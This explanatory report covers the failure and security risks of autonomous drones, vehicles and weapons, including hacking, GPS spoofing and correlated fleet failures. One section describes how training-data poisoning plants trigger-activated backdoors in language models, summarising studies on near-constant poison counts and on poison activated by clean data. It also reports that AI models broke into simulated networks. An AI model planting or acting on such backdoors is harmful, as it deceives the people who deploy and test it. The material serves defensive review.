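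If the reported cause is right, each car did what its designers intended. Stopping is usually sensible when one car cannot determine how to proceed, but dangerous when a hundred cars do it at once on fast roads. Stopping the cars sooner would not have helped, because stopping was the failure. In the formula, each car made one mistake, so only N mattered. A fleet whose cars did not all depend on the same connection would have done less harm.

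The failure also put the service out of use for months. San Vicente (2026) reports in *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* that China suspended robotaxi permits and resumed them only in July. In August, Apollo Go's cars returned to some outlying districts of Wuhan.

### When machines act faster than people

On 6 May 2010 the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of large American companies, fell nearly 10% within minutes. People supervised the market, but trading programs acted much faster than any supervisor could react.

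The cause of this "flash crash" is disputed. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American markets, first blamed a program that sold a large holding in 20 minutes rather than the usual several hours, because nobody had set it to take account of price or time. High-frequency trading programs then amplified the fall. In April 2015 the Justice Department charged a London trader with using algorithms to manipulate the market. A senior official at another regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, held the trader "at least significantly responsible" for an imbalance of orders that helped cause the crash. On that account, the crash was partly due to behavioural manipulation. Scharre reads the independent research as pointing to a combination of causes, which seems the safest conclusion. The accounts agree that automated trading made the fall worse.

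Regulators responded with more "circuit breakers", which halt trading automatically when prices drop too fast. They reduce T to nearly machine speed and work even when no one understands the cause, but they do not prevent the failures. Scharre reports that a few tripped on an average day, and more than 1,000 on one day in August 2015. Circuit breakers also depend on an authority that every trader must obey. Two armies whose weapons begin reacting to each other have no such authority, so each would have to build limits into its own systems.

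### Normal accidents, and people who look for them

Scharre doubts that better testing would make all this unnecessary. He draws on *Normal Accidents*, in which the sociologist Charles Perrow argues that serious accidents are bound to happen eventually in systems whose parts both interact in ways too complex for anyone to foresee and are *tightly coupled*, so that one failure leads to the next before people can step in.

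Perrow's main example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. Moisture from a leaky seal got into an unrelated system and shut off two pumps that cooled the reactor. Emergency pumps started, but somebody had left one of their valves closed, and a repair tag hid the warning light. The reactor shut itself down but stayed hot, and pressure rose. A relief valve opened to let out steam and then stuck open, and its indicator failed. All this took 13 seconds. Each fault was easy to prevent, but nobody had foreseen the combination. The operators needed eight minutes to find the closed valve and two hours and 20 minutes to find the open one. Nobody died, but the cleanup cost $1 billion.

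"Bound to happen eventually" is a weak prediction because it is true of anything with a fixed chance above zero, and the theory gives no rate. Airliners and nuclear plants have become much safer even though they are complex and tightly coupled. But with enough use, even a system with a low accident rate will probably have an accident. Patriot batteries may have had millions of chances to observe friendly aircraft in 2003. If the chance of a wrongful shooting was one in a million each time, the chance of at least one in two million observations would be 86%. So it makes sense to limit the damage a failure can do as well as the chance of failure.

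Software errors are another reason to do so. By Scharre's figures, rigorous testing can reduce them to between 0.1 and 0.5 per 1,000 lines of code. Even at the lower rate, the F-35 fighter, which has more than 20 million lines, would still have at least 2,000 errors. Most would presumably be harmless, but it is hard to know which.

Nobody at Three Mile Island wanted the reactor to fail, but a weapon's enemies want it to fail and will search for the rare condition that causes it. Suppose one situation in a million triggers a flaw. A fleet that meets 1,000 random situations a day will run into the flaw about once every 1,000 days. An adversary who has captured a copy and can test 100,000 different situations a day will find it within ten days.

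The adversary can then exploit the flaw repeatedly. They can trigger it in every unit at once, in a place full of wrong targets, and jam communications to delay the order to stop. This raises both r and T in the formula and makes the assumption of simultaneous failure realistic. Accident records are of little use for estimating this danger because they show only how often the rare condition arises by chance.

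### Average harm and the worst case

People also make terrible mistakes, and some commit atrocities, whereas a machine does not shoot out of panic or revenge. The roboticist Ronald Arkin argued in a 2015 article, which Scharre cites, that a ban was premature because robots could reduce civilian casualties. *AI and Autonomy in War*, from the American research organization CNA, adds that the usual fears about autonomous weapons either assume capabilities the technology does not yet have or ignore the larger process in which armed forces use weapons. It judges the risk to civilians and friendly troops from these concerns to be low. Events in Zaporizhzhia have since weakened the point about technology. The point about process still holds where the process includes people who can stop the weapon.

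Arkin may well be right about the average. Suppose a force with human operators makes 10 wrongful engagements a year. An autonomous force makes only two, but each year has a probability p of a fleet-wide failure that causes 200 more, the table's figure for a slow halt. Its expected total is 2 + 200p, which is below 10 if p is under 4%. If the owner can halt the fleet within two minutes, the failure causes only 50, and the expected total stays below 10 until p reaches 16%. So an owner who accepts Arkin's argument has good reason to want a fast halt.

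Evidence about averages usually omits p. Gasgoo's *Robin Li states at APEC that Apollo Go's safety record is approximately* (2026) reports that in November 2026 Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, put Apollo Go's safety record at about ten times that of human drivers. This is a company's claim about its own product, but it could be true even though the same fleet blocked Wuhan's roads. A failure that injured nobody would barely affect an injury rate, but the next one might block ambulances.

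By this average, 200 wrongful engagements in eight minutes are also no worse than 10 a year for 20 years. A government can investigate, apologise and retrain its soldiers between isolated mistakes. Two hundred strikes on a neighbour's troops in eight minutes could start a war before anyone had worked out what went wrong. If an enemy has already found the flaw, the enemy decides when the fleet fails, so p is no longer a small yearly chance.

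## Checking whether the system can be hacked

Once an owner knows how much damage a system could do, the next step is to find out how an adversary could cause it. Hacking deserves attention first because it gives the adversary the most freedom. Someone who controls a drone's software can write new behaviour and delete any safety limit that exists only as code, while someone who spoofs or manipulates the drone has to work with the behaviour its designers built in.

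### The parts an attacker could reach

The delivery drone has six parts that a reviewer should check.

| Part | What an attacker could gain | Main defence | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control link | Sending the drone commands | Authentication and encryption | Jamming |
| Onboard software | Changing what the drone does | Secure start-up | Flaws in the genuine software |
| Update channel | Changing every drone at once | Signed updates | Theft of the signing key |
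| Suppliers' components | A way in that the buyer doesn't know about | A component list, and separation from critical functions | Flaws that the supplier hasn't found either |
| Operator's station | Giving orders as the operator | A dedicated computer and a second approver | Deception of both people |
| Trained model and its data | Planting a hidden behaviour | Control over the data, and tests of the finished model | A trigger that nobody thinks to test |

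*Authentication* lets the drone check who sent a message. It is easily confused with *encryption*, which scrambles messages so that outsiders can't read them. In a common form of authentication, the operator's station and the drone share a secret key. The station uses the key to calculate a short code from each command and sends both. The drone repeats the calculation and ignores the command if the codes differ. Each command also needs a number that the station has never used before, because otherwise an attacker could record a genuine order to land and replay it later without knowing the key. An attacker can still jam the link with radio noise, so the owner also has to choose what the drone does when it loses contact.

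A *signed update* relies on two keys. The manufacturer keeps a private key, which makes signatures, and every drone carries a public key, which can only check them. A thief who takes a drone apart therefore can't sign updates for the rest of the fleet. But anyone who steals the private key can send all the drones an update they will accept as genuine. A careful manufacturer keeps that key on a machine with no internet connection, requires two employees to use it, and sends each update to a few drones before the rest.

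*Secure start-up* repeats the check whenever someone switches the drone on. A small program, fixed in the chip so that nobody can alter it, checks the signature of the next program before running it. That program checks the one after, and so on until the whole system is running. If an attacker has altered any of these programs, the drone doesn't start. The signatures prove only that the software came from the manufacturer. That software may still have flaws, and an attacker who uses a flaw to get in after start-up can do harm until the next restart.

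Much of that software will come from other companies. The manufacturer should keep a list of every component, so that when somebody announces a flaw in one, the manufacturer can find the affected drones within hours. The list won't reveal a backdoor that a supplier added on purpose. Vignard writes that armed forces increasingly buy civilian technology and try to add military-level security afterwards, which is harder than designing it in.

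An attacker who takes over the operator's station can bypass most of this. The drone will accept the attacker's commands as genuine because they come from the right computer with the right key. The station should therefore be a computer that nobody uses for email or browsing, and commands that could cause permanent harm should need approval from a second person on a separate machine.

*Separation of critical functions* limits what an attacker can do after breaking in. For example, the computer that tracks parcels could report deliveries but have no connection that would let it command the motors. This may be the most valuable defence, since nobody can find every flaw.

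### A hacked car and hackable robots

In July 2015 the security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek took control of a Jeep Cherokee over the internet while a journalist was driving it. They could change its speed, operate its brakes and turn off its engine. They got in through the Uconnect unit, which runs the car's touchscreen and radio. A supplier, Harman, made the unit, according to *Jeep Defect Investigation RQ15004*, a US regulator's file on the case. The flaw would have been little more than a nuisance if the unit had been unable to send commands to the engine and brakes.

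Fiat Chrysler, the Jeep's manufacturer, had already released a fix, but owners had to install it from a USB drive or visit a dealer. According to The Truth About Cars' *FCA Recalls 1.4 Million Cars After Jeep Uconnect Hack* (2015), the company had said the update was for "nothing in particular", which gave owners little reason to hurry. Within days of the publicity, Fiat Chrysler recalled about 1.4 million vehicles. It also blocked remote access to some vehicle systems from the network side, which required nothing from owners or dealers, according to MotorwayAmerica's *Fiat Chrysler recalls 1.4 million vehicles to install anti-hacking software* (2015). The block worked quickly because the company could apply it in one place, but the flawed software stayed in each car until somebody updated it. Fortune (2015) reported a second recall of 7,810 vehicles in September and said the company knew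 of no injuries from hacking.

Unlike the Jeep, a hacked robot has nobody inside who can try to get it to safety. In September 2025 two other security researchers, Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre, published details of a flaw in several robot dogs and humanoid robots made by the Chinese company Unitree. An attacker within Bluetooth range could take complete control of a robot, which could then infect others nearby on its own. The robots checked whether a user was authorised, but they all relied on the same built-in key, so anyone who learned it from one robot could use it on the rest.

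This was a demonstration, not an attack. The researchers said they went public because Unitree had stopped answering them, and Unitree later said it had fixed most of the problems. The robots did use encryption, so a buyer who asked only about that would not have learned of the problems.

### Weaknesses that autonomy adds

Vignard divides the weaknesses of autonomous weapons into those shared by all modern weapons and those unique to autonomous weapons or especially acute in them. The shared weaknesses include software flaws, vulnerable communication links and insecure components. These were already serious in 2014, when Michael Gilmore, then the Pentagon's head of weapons testing, concluded after a review that nearly all the American weapon systems tested had significant vulnerabilities.

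An army could use different software in different weapons to make them less likely to all fail at once, but Vignard points out that this would make it harder for the weapons to work together.

The other group begins with loss of contact, when operators can't tell whether a weapon is working properly or serving an enemy. The longer the weapon is out of contact, the more time an enemy has to find a flaw without anyone noticing. Vignard cites an estimate that software flaws lasted ten months on average before they were found and fixed. One flaw, Heartbleed, remained in many of the world's computers for nearly two and a half years.

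Operators also have trouble recognising an attack on a system that learned its behaviour, because they can't easily trace why it did something. Such systems sometimes solve problems in surprising ways, which is part of their value. But operators who are used to surprises no longer take strange behaviour as a sign that something is wrong.

Most of these differences are matters of degree. A submarine can be out of contact for weeks, but it has a crew who may notice a fault. The trained model differs more from older weapons, because an attacker can corrupt it without changing any conventional code.

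### Backdoors learned from training data

Suppose a military drone learns to recognise vehicles from labelled photographs, and an adversary slips in some pictures of tanks that have a certain painted mark and are labelled as ambulances. Besides learning to recognise vehicles, the model learns to classify anything with that mark as an ambulance. This learned response is called a backdoor, and the mark is its trigger. The adversary can later paint the mark on real tanks. Unlike in ordinary sensor deception, the adversary plants the error during training.

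Ordinary testing misses a backdoor because the model behaves normally when the trigger is absent, and the testers don't know what the trigger is. If the trigger for a language model is a string of ten random letters, there are about 141 trillion possible strings, and a tester who tried a billion of them would have a 1 in 141,000 chance of finding it. Secure start-up doesn't catch the backdoor either, because the manufacturer has signed the corrupted model in good faith.

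Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that an attacker needs about as many documents to poison a large language model as a small one. Researchers had assumed that an attacker had to control a certain percentage of the training data, which would make large models very hard to poison. The team, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 language models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns). They added documents to the training data that taught the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

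A hundred such documents did not work, but 250 worked at every model size, even though the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. The researchers found a similar pattern when they planted a backdoor that made a model comply with harmful requests during fine-tuning, the later and smaller stage of training that adapts a model to its intended use. The number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share of the data, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 examples to 100,000. The models rarely reacted to phrases that resembled the trigger, so a tester who tried a similar phrase would probably get no hint of the backdoor.

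This makes poisoning look more practical, because an attacker who can publish on the web may be able to get 250 documents into a training set, but would find it very difficult to control even 0.1% of the web. However, producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and the study did not test whether it takes more documents to teach something complicated, such as diverting payments in a particular situation. It also did not test whether a backdoor planted early survives the safety training that commercial models receive. In one experiment, further training on clean data slowly weakened the backdoor.

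Adding clean data does not always help, however. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) describes poisoned data that does almost nothing until it is mixed with clean data. In the main example, a model told to answer in German wrote 5,000 lists of numbers, containing no German, for a user called Michael. A second model trained only on these lists never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 ordinary lists written for other users, the second model answered in German 72% of the time if the prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise.

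Their explanation is that every poisoned example contains both the name and the task of listing numbers, so the poisoned data alone doesn't show which one causes the German. The model tends to associate the German with the task, which doesn't come up in ordinary conversation. The clean lists contain the same task without the German, so the model associates the German with the name instead.

The effect also occurred with harmful behaviour, though it was weaker. A model trained on examples of cheating gave misaligned answers 6.7% of the time when the trigger was present. A model trained on a mixture that was one-fifth cheating examples gave them 15.7% of the time with the trigger and 4.5% without it. The 4.5% rate is about the same as the untrained model's.

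Clarke and colleagues tested two small language models and a simple image classifier on data they built for the purpose, so it isn't clear how often this would happen by accident or in a large model. Unrelated clean data usually had a weaker effect or none, and other researchers have found cases where clean data suppresses a poison. Still, a buyer who checks each supplier's data separately could approve every batch and end up with a backdoored model. It makes more sense to test the finished model, repeat the tests after each retraining, and record where all the data came from. Clarke and colleagues also suggest removing tags and templates that identify a source before mixing the data, but have not tested this.

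### AI on both sides

Finding a way into a well-defended network used to take skilled people. On 1 December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, published results from Zero Energy, its hardest *cyber range*, a simulated network for practising attacks. Zero Energy imitates a company doing sensitive research. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the builders did not deliberately leave a way in, but two OpenAI models found one in every completed run without human help. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never found one.

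Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs on a cyber range that took five months to build. Its median time was 15.4 hours and its median cost was $168. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, but took 42.6 hours and cost $429. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost, an attacker could try to break into a hundred networks for about $17,000.

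*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes several conditions that favoured the models. AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally restrict their use for hacking. The network had automated protection on its computers but no security staff, human or AI, to respond to an intrusion. Its software lacked the latest fixes, and one standard Windows protection was off because it didn't work well in the simulation. A configuration error also let the models reach protected services without first breaking into the machines in front of them. On the other hand, AISI thought that better tools, larger budgets or human guidance could improve the models' results. The test shows that careful design alone does not keep such a model out, but it didn't measure how often the models would get past defenders who were watching.

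Cooling Tower, AISI's simulation of an industrial control system, is a closer comparison to a drone than an office network is. A version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved it in three of ten attempts, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* covers tests in which the model had to find previously unknown flaws in real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the challenges rated hard, against 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither solved any in the top category.

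Defenders can use the same abilities to find and repair flaws. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, quotes Richard Horne, head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), as saying in November that large technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update. The developers of the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that many robots and drones use, had fixed more than a thousand in the previous month. Experts had not yet seen a matching rise in the exploitation of flaws.

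Three weeks later the NCSC did report "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. But according to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, every weakness those attackers exploited was already known. So far, AI seems to have helped attackers mainly by letting them exploit known flaws faster and more cheaply, so an owner who installs fixes promptly should be able to stop many of these attacks.

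Dave Chismon, an NCSC technology chief, expects attackers to benefit more from AI than defenders for now, because defenders can't yet use it as freely (Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). An attacker loses very little if its AI agent crashes a server, but a defender whose agent does the same has caused the kind of outage it was supposed to prevent.

### Systems that miss the repairs

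KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that, after the Zero Energy results, the NCSC advised organizations to expose less to the internet and to install fixes within hours. Few autonomous machines can receive fixes that quickly. A weapon on a long patrol may have no network connection, and a vehicle maker may have to repeat safety tests before changing any software.

Suppose AI cuts the time to find and fix a flaw from 300 days (roughly the average Vignard cites) to 10, and an office server installs the fix two days later. A drone that gets new software only at its yearly service would still wait about 180 days for it on average.

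| System | Days exposed before AI | Days exposed with AI | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office server | 302 | 12 | 96% |
| Drone with a yearly service | 480 | 190 | 60% |

The drone benefits too, but its remaining 180 days of exposure are more dangerous than the days it avoids, because once a manufacturer publishes a fix, anyone can compare the old software with the new and work out where the flaw was. Before the fix, an attacker had to find the flaw without that help. AI makes the comparison faster, so a faster supply of published fixes could leave rarely updated machines worse off.

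The electricity industry has a similar problem. POWER Magazine's *Minutes to Exploit—Months to Recover* (2026) reports Siemens Energy's view that AI can exploit a flaw in 15 minutes while utilities take months to recover. Siemens Energy supplies that industry, and the two figures measure different things, but the mismatch is plausible for any equipment that its owner can't easily take out of service.

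Being out of contact has the advantage of keeping attackers out as well. Nobody could have hacked the Zaporizhzhia drones by radio in flight, because they had no antennas. An attacker would have had to reach them before launch, through a supplier or a workshop. For such a system, AI helps most if the owner uses it to search for flaws before launching any copies.

Vignard asks whether the owner could repair the system remotely, recall it, or at least make it shut down safely if a flaw is discovered after launch. If none of these is possible, the owner should assume that any flaw will last for the whole mission, which is a reason to keep missions short. A channel for remote repairs also gives attackers another way in. It is probably worth having on a machine that stays out for months, but a drone that returns every hour can be updated between flights.

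### What to ask for as proof

Suppliers often answer questions about security with a certificate or a completed questionnaire. FedScoop's *Can government and industry prove they’re ready for a cyberattack?* (2026), a commentary on American government networks, points out that a completed assessment can't establish whether current defences and response procedures will work together. A reviewer should ask for evidence that is harder to produce without doing the work:

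- a diagram of every route by which data or commands enter the system, showing what someone who controlled each route could reach
- a live demonstration, on the model for sale, that it rejects an unsigned update, altered software and a replayed command
- the full report of an outside team that tried to break in, including how long they had, what access they received, what they found and whether the fixes worked
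- the dates on which the last few fixes became available and the dates on which nearly all units had them
- the origin of the training data, the names of those who could change it, and test results for the model after its latest training
- the results of an exercise in which the operators had to notice an intruder and regain control.

A test report that lists 20 flaws, all since fixed, can be more reassuring than one that lists none, because testers who found nothing may have had only two days and no access to the software.

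A thorough test that finds no failures supports only a narrow conclusion. If 3,000 randomly chosen trials produce no failure, the owner can be 95% confident that the system fails in fewer than about one in 1,000 trials of that kind. But attackers don't choose their attempts at random, and a system with a backdoor triggered by one particular phrase could pass all 3,000 trials. The result also applies only to the version tested, so an updated or retrained system needs new tests.

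How much a clean test shows also depends on how capable the testers were. In AISI's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol never broke into the Zero Energy network, but GPT-6 Astra then broke into it in every run it completed. An owner who relies on a clean test should note which tools the testers used, and repeat the test when attackers can get better ones.

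## Checking whether its sensors can be deceived

A drone with unaltered software will still go to the wrong place if its sensors give it false data. Satellite navigation needs the closest check, because drones, ships, aircraft and many weapons rely on it and its civil signals are easy to imitate. Bhatti and Humphreys point out in *Hostile Control of Ships via False GPS Signals* that most civil signals are unencrypted and follow a published format, whereas military GPS signals are unpredictable by design.

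### How a receiver finds its position

Each navigation satellite broadcasts the time and the data needed to work out where it is. The receiver measures how long the signal took to arrive and multiplies the delay by the speed of light to get a distance. Its own clock is cheap, however, and an error of a millionth of a second changes every distance by 300 m. The receiver therefore has four unknowns, three coordinates and a clock error, and needs at least four satellites to solve for them. Sanz Subirana, Juan Zornoza and Hernández-Pajares (2011), in *Code Based Positioning (SPS)*, give this equation for each satellite j:

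Rⱼ − Dⱼ ≈ √[(xⱼ − x)² + (yⱼ − y)² + (zⱼ − z)²] + c·δt

Rⱼ is the measured distance, and Dⱼ contains known corrections, such as atmospheric delay. The satellite is at (xⱼ, yⱼ, zⱼ) and the receiver at (x, y, z), c is the speed of light, and δt is the receiver's clock error. The receiver starts with an estimate, compares the distances it implies with the measured ones, adjusts the estimate to reduce the differences, and repeats. Even starting from the centre of the Earth usually leads to the right answer in a few rounds.

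With more than four satellites, no position fits every measurement exactly, so the receiver uses the one that fits best. The remaining differences help reveal faults, because measurements from a satellite with a broken clock won't match the rest.

This check doesn't work against a competent spoofer, who chooses a false position and broadcasts the signals that a receiver there would pick up. The equations then give the false position, with only small differences remaining. If all the false signals come from one transmitter, they arrive with the same extra delay, which the receiver treats as an error in its own clock.

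Jamming drowns the genuine signals in noise, leaving the receiver with no position. *GNSS Radio Frequency Interference Safety Risk Assessment* (2026), from the airlines' trade association IATA, rates spoofing as the greater safety risk because crews usually notice jamming at once, while spoofing may set off no warning. A false position can also corrupt other equipment. An airliner's terrain warning system uses satellite positions, so spoofing can trigger a false warning to pull up, or prevent a real one when there is a mountain ahead.

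### The Texas demonstrations

In June 2012, at the invitation of the US Department of Homeland Security, a University of Texas team sent false GPS signals to a small drone at White Sands, New Mexico. UT Austin's *Todd Humphreys' Research Team Demonstrates First Successful GPS Spoofing of UAV* (2012) describes the test as the first known unequivocal demonstration of drone spoofing. The drone was hovering about 18 m above the ground, more than 600 m from the transmitter. *Drone Hack* (Shepard, Bhatti and Humphreys, 2012) reports that the false signals made the drone appear to be rising, so its autopilot flew it down. A safety pilot was ready to take over.

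The drone measured its height with an altimeter and ignored the height from GPS. But its software also used the vertical speed from GPS, and spoofing that speed was enough to force the drone down. A buyer who asked whether the drone relied on GPS for its height could have received a truthful "no" and wrongly concluded that GPS spoofing couldn't force it down.

The team controlled the drone only briefly. Steering a drone to a chosen place is difficult because the spoofer has to track its true position and predict how its autopilot will react. Making it crash is much easier, so the difficulty of steering should not reassure owners if a crash alone could kill someone.

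A year later the team tried a 65-metre yacht, the White Rose of Drachs, about 30 miles off the Italian coast. They shifted its reported position slightly, and the crew corrected a deviation that didn't exist. After several such corrections the yacht was hundreds of metres from its intended track. UT Austin News' *Spoofing a Superyacht at Sea* (2013) reports that no alarm sounded, and that the chart showed a straight line while the yacht's wake was visibly curved. The test shows that false signals can lead a crew off course, but the team had the owner's permission and transmitted from on board, so it doesn't show how easily an outsider could do the same.

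Human supervision didn't help, because the crew were watching a display that showed the false position. Bhatti and Humphreys compare this with the cruise ship Royal Majesty in 1995. A cable to its GPS antenna came loose, and the navigation system began estimating the position from compass and speed without the crew noticing. They misidentified one buoy, ignored the absence of another, and ran aground off Nantucket after drifting 31 km off course. Ships now have clearer alarms for a lost signal and usually carry a second receiver. Neither helps against spoofing, because the receivers never lose a signal and both pick up the same false signals.

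### The captured RQ-170

In December 2011 Iran displayed a largely intact RQ-170, an American stealth drone that the CIA had been operating. In The Christian Science Monitor's *Iran hijacked US drone, says Iranian engineer*, an unnamed engineer said that an Iranian team had jammed the drone's communications, which put it on autopilot, and then used false GPS signals to make it land in Iran as if it were at its base in Afghanistan.

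Some Western experts found Iran's claim to have hijacked the drone plausible, but most of those in The Christian Science Monitor's *Did Iran hijack the 'beast'?* did not. Iran would first have had to find a stealth aircraft, which they thought its radars could not do. The drone also used encrypted GPS signals, which are very hard to counterfeit. They thought a mechanical failure was more likely, and one retired American general argued that a country with such a capability would keep it secret. An unnamed US official, quoted by Lawfare, called the claim "ludicrous".

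Some of these objections have been answered. Iran had recently received a Russian jamming system that might have detected the drone's radio signals. The engineer didn't know at first that the interview would be published, so the claim is somewhat less likely to have been a propaganda boast. Shepard and colleagues call the Iranian claims "highly questionable", but mention a conjecture that Iran could have jammed the military signals and counterfeited the civil ones, if the drone's designers had allowed it to fall back on civil signals. The Resilient Navigation and Timing Foundation (RNTF), which campaigns for backups to GPS, adds in *Drone Shoot Down* (2019) that American officials denied any spoofing but never explained how the drone got so far off course.

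The claim remains unproven, and the Texas test does little to support it because that drone used civil signals. Even so, the claim gives anyone buying a military system good reason to ask whether the system ever accepts civil signals when it loses the encrypted ones.

### How common interference has become

For airliners, interference is now routine. IATA (2026) says that reports of jamming rose by 67% between 2023 and 2025, and reports of spoofing by 193%. Some of that rise may come from crews who have learned to recognise and report it. IATA also has data that aircraft record automatically, which don't depend on anybody filing a report:

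| Year | GPS signal losses per 1,000 flights |
|---|---|
| 2021 | 28.1 |
| 2022 | 30.9 |
| 2023 | 39.9 |
| 2024 | 56.1 |
| 2025 (provisional) | 57.1 |

The rate of signal loss rose by 43% from 2023 to 2025, with almost all of the increase coming between 2023 and 2024. But this rate is a poor measure of spoofing, since a receiver that accepts false signals may never register a loss. IATA is still developing a measure of spoofing.

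Airliners usually cope with satellite-navigation interference because they have crews, other instruments and ground-based radio beacons. *Safe Flight Operations in a more fragmented and conflicted world*, a presentation by Careen, IATA's head of operations and safety, urges governments to keep those beacons until something equally robust can replace them. A delivery drone normally has no receiver for the beacons, and it might have to navigate without satellites for a long time. In IATA's sample of about 370,000 flights, satellite receivers exposed to interference often took more than 30 minutes to recover.

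Governments are not well prepared either. *Aviation Cybersecurity* (2026), by the US Congress's audit office (GAO), found that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had not finished assessing the risks from spoofing and jamming, and couldn't detect all such threats in real time. The report also warned that text messages between controllers and pilots are poorly authenticated, so someone could send a fake message cancelling a flight's clearance. Spoofing is therefore a danger for any data a system accepts from outside, including instructions.

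A Georgia Tech study of 367,000 ships found 22 GPS spoofing hot spots, according to RNTF's *367,000-Ship Study, 22 GPS Spoofing Hot Spots* (2026). Interference also occurs far from any war. *GPS Interference Off California Offers Warning for Global Shipping* (Haley and Goward, 2026) describes radio calls from seven ships approaching the port of Long Beach on the night of 29 January 2026. Yachting Monthly's *MCA tells maritime sector to plan for life without GPS* (2026) reports that in October the British maritime agency told the industry to plan for disruption and practise navigating without GPS.

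### How long an inertial sensor can help

The usual first check on a satellite position is an inertial sensor. It measures acceleration, from which a computer calculates speed and then distance travelled. It needs no outside signal, so an adversary can't deceive it with false satellite signals. Its weakness is that small errors build up. If the sensor has a constant error, or *bias*, the position error after a time t is

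½ × bias × t².

For a bias of 0.01 m/s², and for a sensor a hundred times more accurate, this gives:

| Time since the last trusted position | Error with a bias of 0.01 m/s² | Error with a bias of 0.0001 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 18 m | 0.2 m |
| 5 minutes | 450 m | 4.5 m |
| 30 minutes | 16 km | 160 m |

If a spoofer suddenly shifts the satellite position by 100 m, the shift stands out after one minute, when the cheaper sensor could be wrong by only 18 m. After five minutes the sensor could itself be wrong by 450 m, and the computer can't tell which source is at fault. The cheaper sensor can reveal a 100 m shift for about two minutes and 20 seconds. The better sensor can do so for about 24 minutes, which is only ten times as long, because the error grows with the square of the time. The formula leaves out other errors, such as a wrong heading, and overstates the effect of bias over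 long periods, but it is accurate enough to show that a drone can't rely on a cheap sensor during a half-hour outage.

The check also needs a trusted starting position. Navigation software normally uses satellite positions to continually correct the inertial position estimate. If the satellite positions are already false, the corrections make the inertial estimate false too, so the two sources agree and the check does not detect the error.

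Ships have a similar problem because a slow attack looks just like an unexpected ocean current, and a current of half a knot moves a ship about 900 m in an hour. Bhatti and Humphreys found that even the best combination of a compass, speed measurements and a model of the ship's motion could not reliably detect a subtle attack before the ship was dangerously far off course. A system that travels for more than a few minutes therefore needs another source of position independent of the satellites.

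### Defences and their gaps

The cheapest defence is to limit how far one sensor can move the position estimate. The software predicts where the drone should be and rejects a satellite position that is too far away. Suppose it checks once a minute and allows a difference of 20 m, just above the inertial sensor's drift. It will reject the 100 m jump, but a spoofer who shifts the position by 10 m a minute will pass every check and move the estimate 600 m in an hour. A tighter limit would reject genuine positions. Even the 20 m limit would reject them after a five-minute outage, when the drone's own estimate could be off by 450 m, so the limit has to widen the longer an outage lasts. A second limit, on the total shift since the last independent position, would catch the slow attack if the system can occasionally get an independent position.

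*Signed signals* let a receiver check that a message came from a real satellite. Galileo, the European Union's satellite navigation system, began offering them for free in 2025. A satellite sends a short code with its data and later releases the key needed to check the code. A forger doesn't have the key until it is public, and by then the receiver no longer accepts codes made with it. The receiver needs suitable software, and its own roughly correct clock to tell whether a code arrived in time.

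The signature covers the content of the message but not how long it took to arrive, so an adversary can still falsify the distances by rebroadcasting genuine signals with a delay. Shepard and colleagues preferred to put the signature in the part of the signal that receivers use to measure distance, which makes such attacks harder. The GPS proposals they described in 2012 left five minutes between checks of each signal, long enough for the cheaper inertial sensor to drift by 450 m. Galileo's checks are more frequent. Signatures don't prevent jamming, and they give little protection to a receiver that also accepts unsigned signals from other systems, unless it gives the signed ones priority.

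A receiver with several antennas can compare the directions that signals come from. Genuine signals come from satellites spread across the sky, while those from a single spoofer all come from the same direction. This is a strong check because the spoofer can't hide this shared direction by improving its signals. The check could fail against several coordinated transmitters, but these are much harder to arrange. Its main drawback is the extra equipment, which matters little on a ship but is a real burden on a drone that weighs a few kilograms. Measuring signal strength needs less equipment, but it misses a spoofer whose signals are only slightly stronger than the real ones.

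Antennas and software that filter out jamming signals can also help. The Dutch survey company Fugro has fitted them to several ships after interference in the Gulf left it unable to do some of its work. Its chief executive says the equipment "makes a difference already", according to MarineLink's *Fugro Arms Survey Fleet Against GPS Jamming After $28M Earnings Hit* (2026). The $28 million covers all disruption linked to the Iran war, including restrictions on ship movements, not just jamming.

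*Comparison with cameras or terrain* lets the system find its position without satellites. The drone matches camera images of the ground against stored images, as the Russian drones in Zaporizhzhia reportedly did. This method needs up-to-date maps and enough computing power, and it works badly in fog, at night without a suitable camera, and over water or snow. If the software uses the satellite position to decide which part of the map to search, the result still partly depends on the satellite signal.

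Ships could check their position by comparing the water's depth with maps of the seabed, but detailed maps cover only a tiny fraction of the seabed. Near land, a crew can lay the radar picture over the chart. Bhatti and Humphreys think this would improve security significantly if crews did it properly. But tides and imprecise charts often cause mismatches even without an attack, so many crews don't trust the comparison.

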